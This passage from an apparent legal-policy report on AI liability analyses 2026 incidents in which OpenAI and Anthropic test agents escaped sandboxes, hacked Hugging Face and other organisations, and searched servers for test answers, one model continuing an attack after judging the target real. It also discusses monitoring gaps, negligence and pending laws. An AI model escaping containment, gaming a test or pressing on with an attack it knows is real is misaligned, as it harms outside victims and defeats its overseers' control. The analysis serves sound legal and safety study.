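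LobbyControl suspects that many companies underreport their lobbying spending. But when the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the resulting corrections added only about €2.5 million and removed about €45 million. As in the United States, companies don't have to say how much they spent on AI or on any particular law.

### Calls to bring the directive back

The debate over liability resumed after the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). On 22 October, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for new liability rules. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, replied that it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance" from national governments.

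Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member of the European Parliament, said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari had helped lead Parliament's work on the package that delayed part of that rulebook.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Product liability will soon cover defective software as well as defective chargers, which weakens the comparison. Van Sparrentak also demanded that a new law cover testing and development, where the gap is clearer. Product liability generally applies only once a company has put a product on the market, but an AI agent can break into someone's system while its developer is still testing it.

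Some support for new rules now comes from the industry. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

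## Is a company answerable for what its AI does on its own?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. As in the coat case, an AI system did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no person had decided to do it.

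### The break-ins

OpenAI ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it left out the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The agents got out and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on dozens of those servers, and they copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events but reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

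Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that its own security team discovered it, and its later timeline begins with an internal alert on 19 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In either version, OpenAI did not learn of the attack until about six days after it ended.

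Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models broke into real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, with the earliest cases dating from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued its attack even after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

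OpenAI called its case "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model alignment failure. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a statement about repairs rather than an admission of legal liability.

### Why the hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is a criminal statute, but it also lets people sue if a violation causes them damage or loss. Its main provisions require both an act and a state of mind, and a company's state of mind normally comes from its employees.

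| Provision | Act | Required state of mind | Difficulty in the OpenAI case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a)(2) | Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access | No employee meant to enter Hugging Face's systems |
| (a)(4) | Entering a computer to commit fraud | Knowing access and intent to defraud | No employee knew of the access or meant to defraud anyone |
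| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | No employee meant to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intentional access and recklessness about damage | The test may have been reckless, but no employee intended the access |
| (a)(5)(C) | Entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access only | No employee intended the access |

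*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes a plausible case under the recklessness provision. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, removed the safeguards and left even a restricted link to the outside. This may well be reckless, but the provision applies recklessness only to the damage, and someone must still have entered the computer intentionally.

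The two precedents the lawyers cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. But Morris designed his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI built a sandbox to keep its agents out of them.

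In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner alleged that a remote software update from Porsche had damaged the car's system. The court let the claim under the Act go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Porsche had sent the update on purpose. Both cases help a plaintiff when the defendant chose to access a computer but didn't expect the damage. They don't show that a company intends access it tried to prevent.

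A prosecutor might answer that OpenAI did intend its models to break into computers, though not the ones they broke into. The argument is a little stronger against Anthropic. In one of its tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, so a model that followed the instruction literally could attack the real company. But Anthropic thought the target was imaginary, and an honest mistake of this kind usually counts against intent.

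Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says that a company would have to be at least reckless, which would mean being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. The usual American definition of recklessness is less strict, requiring only that someone consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That would make it easier to prove that OpenAI was reckless, though not that it intended the access.

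In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to prioritise cases under the Act against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can lead prosecutors to bring more cases, but it can't change the state-of-mind requirement that Congress wrote into the statute. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a record of careful risk assessment can be a defence against recklessness, though the same record could also prove that the company knew about the risk.

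A civil claim under the Act requires a violation, so it faces the same problem with intent. The Act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face would therefore have a better chance with an ordinary negligence claim. Weil notes that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same, and favours a form of strict liability.

### Hugging Face doesn't sue, but California does

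About ten days after OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would not take legal action "at this time". He had already said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Instead of damages, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted lawmakers to work out a legal framework for this kind of risk.

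Hugging Face's decision not to sue is weak evidence about whether it had a good claim. The two companies were working together on the investigation, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. A lawsuit would have put that relationship at risk. But as long as Hugging Face doesn't sue, no court will decide whether OpenAI owes it anything.

Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records of the attack, earlier incidents and any staff concerns about safety. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), also asked OpenAI to stop running such tests until it could show that it controlled them, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. They wrote only that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection, privacy and other laws. A court could impose penalties if the records were destroyed after the request, but the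 request itself doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Members of a US Senate subcommittee also sent Sam Altman written questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

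California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. It avoided the hacking law's problem with intent by bringing two other claims. One is unfair competition, partly on the ground that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The other is public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents.

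*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 for each defendant. It could be much larger if the court counted a misleading statement once for each person who saw it. The suit may do little for Hugging Face, because repayment under California's unfair competition law generally covers money the defendant took from someone, not the cost of cleaning up after an attack.

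OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to its technical report, an independent investigation it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations. These steps are relevant to how OpenAI behaved after the attack, but they don't rebut the claim that the company should have prevented it.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

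Some commentators blamed the attack on human hubris rather than rogue AI, because people at OpenAI chose to run a dangerous test with the safeguards off. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". California makes the same argument in legal terms, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The opposing view is that nobody could have predicted these events. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining software flaws that the software's maker didn't know about. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a court assessing negligence would have to ask whether this was an unavoidable accident or something nobody could have foreseen. Tokson added that the standards were "all a bit unwritten", since no AI agent had done this before.

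OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contain the best evidence on this question. They list several warnings in the weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the hacking test, and on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it |
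| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service |
| 5–6 July | Staff took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and removed shared login details |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not understand what the message board meant, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. So different people knew different parts of what was happening, which makes it less likely that any one of them knowingly ignored the danger. But this doesn't help OpenAI much against a negligence claim, because a careful company would make sure such warnings reached the people who could stop the test.

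A defendant is usually liable for negligence only if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm, though not necessarily the exact way it came about. OpenAI's sandbox was meant partly to prevent uncontrolled activity on outside networks, so the company would find it hard to argue that such activity was unforeseeable. It would do better to argue that its precautions were reasonable, given what it knew in early July.

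That argument has a weakness too. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read many of its models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that system with hindsight by then, so the July version might not have done as well. But Delangue told Fortune (2026) that checking what agents have been doing was "101 of agent monitoring", and a court might agree.

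Anthropic would probably find it harder to claim that it was surprised by how its models got out, because they used a connection that it had failed to check. Anthropic itself said that measures such as checking internet access and monitoring the tests in real time could have helped. Calo expects that proving foreseeability in future cases "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

### What the word "rogue" leaves out

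Calling the models rogue may affect who takes the blame. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that OpenAI's first statement presented a failure of control as evidence of how powerful its models were. She thinks this framing leads politicians to the wrong remedies. The day after OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress proposed a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick objects that a shutdown switch addresses an overly powerful machine, whereas in this incident OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and exposed an outsider to harm with "no clear liability". She would rather see incident reporting, audits of testing and liability to third parties.

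Klonick goes too far in writing that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That describes Anthropic's open connection, which Anthropic disclosed a day later, better than OpenAI's sandbox, where the agents had to find unknown flaws. A shutdown switch might have helped if OpenAI had noticed the attack in time. But Klonick is right that the power of the models doesn't excuse the company. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and argues that the company should therefore have been more careful.

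### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were arguing about this problem long before AI agents could hack anything. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that machines that learn could cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
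2. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition by specifying what the machine does, and the operator meets it by following the instructions.
3. A machine that learns acts on rules that its maker did not write and that may change with experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control it.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does as a result of learning.
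5. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that people can sensibly blame.
6. Society must therefore stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that some harm has no responsible party.

The argument fits the attack on Hugging Face fairly well. OpenAI trained its models by rewarding successful results, and nobody wrote a rule telling the models to look for answers on another company's servers.

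The usual reply to Matthias is that people can have enough control over a machine to be responsible for it without controlling each thing it does. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that a military commander can be responsible for an autonomous weapon because the commander controls whether it inflicts harm, even without choosing each target. OpenAI likewise chose to start the test, remove the safeguards and resume after the compromise in early July. If its staff knew that the models were unpredictable, they could be to blame for taking the risk. This reply is weaker when people took every sensible precaution, or when nobody had reason to consider that kind of harm.

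*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that responsibility includes more than blame. A company can have a duty to explain what happened, or to prevent the next incident, even if nobody there deserves punishment. OpenAI accepted part of this responsibility when it published its technical report, though California's complaint is partly that the company didn't explain enough.

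For liability, the most important objection is that the law already makes people pay for harms they did not control or deserve blame for. Employers pay for their employees' wrongs, and in many US states dog owners pay for bites even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Matthias thought the gap applied to legal liability as well as moral blame, but a legislature can close the legal gap by naming someone who must pay. Peter Königs goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) and questions whether such gaps are as worrying as many philosophers assume.

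People may still want someone to punish, and John Danaher (2016) warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that this wish could lead them to choose a scapegoat. The mock jurors who assigned some fault to the AI system in the study by Nguyen and colleagues were perhaps looking for a culprit too.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish warned that the human operator closest to an accident may become the scapegoat, often despite having had little real control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

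One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots reacted badly. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish pointed out that years of automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, though they were still expected to take over in an emergency.

A later case shows how criminal law can have the same effect. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers. Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

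At OpenAI, the easiest people to blame would be the on-call responders who advised on 27 June that the test could continue, because they made a specific mistake on a specific day. Whoever decided to run the tests without the reasoning monitors had more influence over the outcome, but that decision is harder to trace to one moment or one person. A civil court would probably make OpenAI pay for the responders' carelessness, as employers usually must. Individuals face more risk in criminal cases and internal discipline.

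Elish's warning also applies to human approval, a common safety measure. Suppose the retailer in the coat case requires a clerk to approve every risky step its agent takes. If the clerk gets 400 requests a day and ten seconds for each, the clerk will sometimes approve a bad one. The retailer could then blame the break-in on human error, although it had designed a job that nobody could do well. A court could avoid blaming the clerk unfairly by asking whether the approval process gave the clerk enough time and information.

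### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers developers, deployers and users alike, so it doesn't decide which of them should pay.

It also leaves most other arguments alone. The table applies it to the retailer whose shopping agent corrupted the warehouse firm's database.

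| Argument | Allowed? | What the retailer might say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI acted autonomously | No | The agent chose to break in, so the agent caused the damage and we didn't |
| Something else caused the harm | Yes | The database was already failing |
| The harm was unforeseeable | Yes | Nobody would expect a request for a coat to lead to a break-in |
| Someone else was at fault | Yes | The AI company knew that its model guessed passwords |
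| Another recognised defence applies | Yes | The warehouse firm sued after the legal deadline |

The retailer can also deny that it was careless, because AB 316 doesn't remove the warehouse firm's duty to prove its case.

AB 316 probably matters most for causation. In tort law, an independent act by someone else can sometimes break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Without AB 316, a company could argue that its own AI agent was that independent actor. The law blocks this argument, so a defendant who wants to share the blame has to point to another person or organisation.

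However, a company that can't defend itself by saying its AI acted on its own may still be able to argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the AI did. Judges will have to separate the two arguments, and the difference could be small when a model does something new. If Hugging Face sued under California law, OpenAI could not use the first argument, but it could still say that it didn't expect its agents to get out again after the repairs of early July. Hugging Face would respond by pointing to the warnings from May and June.

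## Negligence: liability for failing to take reasonable care

Someone in the United States who sues over harm from an AI system will probably sue for negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) says that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, partly because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. The claimant has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. AI complicates all four, but especially breach, where a court has to decide how much safety work was enough.

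### Duty

Almost everyone has a duty to take care not to cause foreseeable physical injury or property damage. The duty is much narrower for harm that is only financial or emotional. This is a problem because AI systems mostly act through words and software, so much of the harm they cause is financial or emotional.

Suppose a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. A human salesperson would be liable for fraud, but the agent is not a legal person and the developer never meant to deceive anyone. A negligence claim against the developer would usually fail too, because the customer lost only money. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". In what may be a milder case, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*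 (2025).

Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Breaking into a computer is a crime, so under this duty the warehouse firm in the coat case could claim its $70,000 of lost orders without showing that a corrupted database is damaged property. It would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

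### Breach and the Hand formula

To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, courts consider how foreseeable the risk was, how serious the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards were, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. In its modern form, the Hand formula says that a defendant should take a precaution if

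B < ΔP × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP is how much it lowers the probability of the loss, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. A $2 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million. Because the safeguard costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

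| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $2 million |
| Chance of the loss | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $5 million |
| Who pays if the loss happens | The developer, if the victims can prove causation | The victims |

If the developer adds the safeguard and skips no other worthwhile precaution, but the loss happens anyway, the developer owes nothing and the victims bear the whole $1 billion.

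Juries rarely see numbers like these, and judges usually just tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done. But the formula shows what the two sides would argue about. The cost of a safeguard is fairly easy to establish, but the answer in this example depends on how much the safeguard lowers the probability of harm, which is harder to establish. If it lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent $1 million in expected harm, and the developer could reasonably skip it. The break-even point is 0.2 percentage points, and nobody can measure the risk of a rare disaster from a new model that precisely.

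A court could consider what other developers do, but a common practice can still be careless. Hand ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners were careless not to carry working radios, although few tugs had them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards may already carry legal weight, because US courts ask what is reasonable, not just what is common. One example is the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A developer that ignored it could have trouble explaining why, even if its rivals ignored it too. The newest models, however, may have no settled standard, and most of the people who know the risks best work for the companies that might be sued.

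### Inferring carelessness from what the AI did

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own safety work. Claimants can get some of it through court-ordered disclosure, but this costs money and makes the outcome less certain, so some will accept a low settlement or never sue.

Tort law sometimes lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may conclude that someone in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody can say exactly what went wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI. A claimant who showed that a model had plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove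 that it had been careful.

Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor who criticised the Illinois liability shield, also argues that courts can infer fault from the circumstances. This weakens the objection that victims can't prove negligence by companies whose systems they can't inspect.

The inference depends on the assumption that careful developers' models rarely behave this way. Barrels almost never fall out of well-run warehouses, but if every developer's agents occasionally guess passwords despite the best available training, one break-in is weak evidence that a particular developer was careless. A jury might also find it hard to distinguish a malfunction from an ordinary mistake. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible tests, including whether the behaviour would be a crime if a human did it and whether it went against the developer's intentions.

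### Causation and damage

The claimant must also show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. In the $1 billion example, the safeguard halves the risk, so it would have prevented about half of the losses that happen without it. Victims normally have to show that it would *more likely than not* have prevented their own loss, which means a chance above 50%, so a developer could admit that it was negligent and still win.

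The victims would therefore need evidence of how this particular loss happened. If the safeguard would have blocked guessed passwords, and records show that the agent guessed one to get in, the 50% average no longer matters much. Running the model again may not help, because the same instruction can produce different behaviour each time. Detailed records of what AI agents do are therefore very valuable to claimants, and a deployer that keeps none could make a good claim impossible to prove.

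Victims must also prove that the harm was foreseeable. If Ryan Calo is right that past incidents make later ones easier to foresee, this will be easier for future victims to prove than for the first ones.

Damage is usually the simplest element to prove, since a claimant can show repair bills or medical records. The main difficulty is the size of the loss. Few people sue over small losses, even if an agent has caused thousands of them, and a very large loss may exceed everything the developer owns.

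### When the developer can't pay

For losses that large, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer better reasons to be careful than strict liability does. A company can't lose more than its assets. If it will go bankrupt whether it causes $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage, strict liability, which makes it pay regardless of care, gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Under negligence, the company still has a reason to take extra care, because doing so might persuade a jury that it owes nothing.

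In one of the article's examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause a disaster that would cost $200 billion. It can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below show the cost of each programme plus the developer's expected liability, which is the chance of disaster times the $5 billion it has to lose.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable |
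| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The basic programme is cheapest for the developer under strict liability, while the advanced one is cheapest under negligence, as Ramakrishnan's argument predicts. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and reduces expected loss by another $800 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. So negligence helps here only if courts require less care than the formula does, or if the developer has other reasons to be careful, such as its reputation. Ramakrishnan accepts that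 the incentive depends on how closely courts' idea of reasonable care matches actual reductions in risk.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan defends negligence only with qualifications. The most serious is that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The developer in the $1 billion example might learn of the 1% risk only by running an expensive test. If it runs the test, it has to spend $2 million on the safeguard or risk a jury seeing its report. If it skips the test, the victims have to prove the risk some other way. They could argue that skipping the test was careless, but they would have to convince a jury that the test would have found something.

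The list of missed warnings in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack is as useful to anyone who wants to sue as it is to other developers, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to put less in writing.

Lawsuits can also bring information out, because a claimant who has to prove fault has a reason to look for it. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, claim that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model a day before Google's. The claim has not been proven in court, but several later lawsuits repeat it. Nobody seems to have established whether lawsuits against AI companies reveal more information than they suppress.

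Ramakrishnan believes no change to the liability rules would fully solve this problem. According to a summary of the article, tort liability is "actively perverse" in some respects, and government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to investigate AI risks in advance (Ramakrishnan). This is a stronger case for regulation than the usual complaint that courts are slow, because it would apply even if courts decided every case correctly.

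Herbosch (2025), who teaches at KU Leuven in Belgium, is more confident in existing law in *Liability for AI Agents*. He accepts that developers and deployers can't fully anticipate what their AI agents will do. But human decisions are imperfect too, and Herbosch argues that tort law has dealt with similar problems before and needs "targeted, nuanced refinements" rather than an overhaul.

The two articles are closer than this suggests, since Ramakrishnan's proposals on duty and malfunctions are also refinements. Herbosch's argument is strongest for everyday cases like the warehouse firm's, where the loss is modest and judges can compare the facts with older cases. It is less relevant to a developer that could cause $200 billion of damage, or one that has stopped looking for risks.

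### The UK legal statement

English lawyers have reached a similar conclusion to Herbosch's. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement finds that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement covers only unintentional harm. The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict, its reasoning is opaque and its users have limited control over it, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains.

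The statement also reaches two conclusions that affect deployers, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*:

- A business can't avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it.
- Professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, and also for not using it when a competent colleague would have done so.

The second point could matter a great deal in medicine. If most radiologists come to use an AI tool that catches tumours they would otherwise miss, a radiologist who refuses to use it may be negligent.

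Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version also says more about non-delegable duties of care, which an organisation can't get rid of by giving the work to somebody else. Hospitals owe such duties to patients in some situations. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a hospital that gave a task to an AI system might be liable for a careless result even if its own staff had done nothing wrong.

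There are two reasons to be cautious about the statement's optimism. First, the Taskforce's job includes promoting the use of English law for new technology, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), so the Taskforce was unlikely to conclude that English law couldn't deal with AI harms. Second, a legal system can resolve a dispute without compensating the victim, as negligence law does when everyone took reasonable care. The Taskforce set out to describe the law and did not consider whether that outcome is good.

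### Duties of care in federal bills

Congress could write a duty of care into a statute instead of leaving it to judges. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

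The commerce secretary could also ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In the $1 billion example, an official could ask about the missing $2 million safeguard before release instead of after the loss. If auditors could run their own tests, a developer would gain less by not looking for risks.

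Another Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a broader duty. Senator Marsha Blackburn released the nearly 300-page text in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The table compares the two proposals. Its details of Blackburn's draft come from Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026), except for the Federal Trade Commission's role, which comes from Ramakrishnan's article.

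| | Negotiators' draft | Trump America AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owes the duty | Developers of the most capable models | Developers and deployers |
| What they must prevent | Catastrophic risks | Foreseeable harm |
| Who enforces it | The commerce secretary | The Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general could also bring claims over defective or unreasonably dangerous systems |
| Effect on state law | Blocks state laws on certain risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons | Blocks some state AI rules but allows stronger protections |

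Neither duty would clearly help the warehouse firm. Its $100,000 loss is far from a catastrophe. Blackburn's duty looks more promising, but a January description that Ramakrishnan quotes refers to "foreseeable harm to users", and the warehouse firm wasn't a user. If that wording survived, the duty would protect the customer who wanted the coat but not the firm whose database the agent corrupted.

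The reports on the negotiators' draft do not mention any right for victims to sue either. The draft could even leave some victims worse off if its ban on state laws about certain risks extended to ordinary tort claims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators had not published any text by mid-September, so it is impossible to tell whether the ban goes that far. Rozen also could not establish what would count as "reasonable", the same question that makes breach so hard to judge in court.

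More than a dozen groups wrote to senators on 16 September asking for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). The negotiators' draft might have met the demand for audits, but it conflicted with the demand for state freedom. President Trump suggested that existing law was enough. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

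### Safe harbours for audited companies

A safe harbour defines in advance what counts as reasonable care. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. In an early version, certification gave a developer a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Unlike the Illinois liability shield, SB 813 relied on an outside body to check the developer's work.

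Supporters can argue that experts who examine a model before its release will judge it better than a jury that already knows it went wrong. A developer would also have a reason to show its test results to someone, which could reduce its incentive to avoid looking for risks. Hyperdimensional adds that innovative technologies, such as COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers, often have limited exposure to tort claims. But the US government reviews vaccines and licenses rocket launches itself, so these examples support a safe harbour only if the certifiers are about as strict as the government.

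If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a lenient certifier will attract more business. The state could withdraw its approval from a bad certifier, but it might not notice the problem until after a disaster.

Standards can also become outdated. Suppose the certifier's checklist doesn't mention the $2 million safeguard because it was invented last month. The developer can skip the safeguard and keep its protection, even though it should pay for the safeguard under the Hand formula. If the $1 billion loss happens, the victims have no claim against the developer, even if its own engineers had recommended the safeguard. Ramakrishnan favours advance regulation but would keep tort law as a backstop, because regulators may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence. Private certifiers could have both problems.

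A less drastic option is to let certification create only a presumption of reasonable care, as Colorado's original AI Act did for companies that followed its rules. Victims could then rebut it with evidence such as the engineers' recommendation. Because the audit would give developers less certainty, fewer might volunteer for one.

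## Product liability: treating an AI system as a product

A victim who can't prove that a developer was careless may still win a product liability claim by proving that the product was defective. US courts have only begun to decide whether an AI system is a product, and what counts as a defect in software whose answer to the same question can vary each time.

### Three kinds of defect

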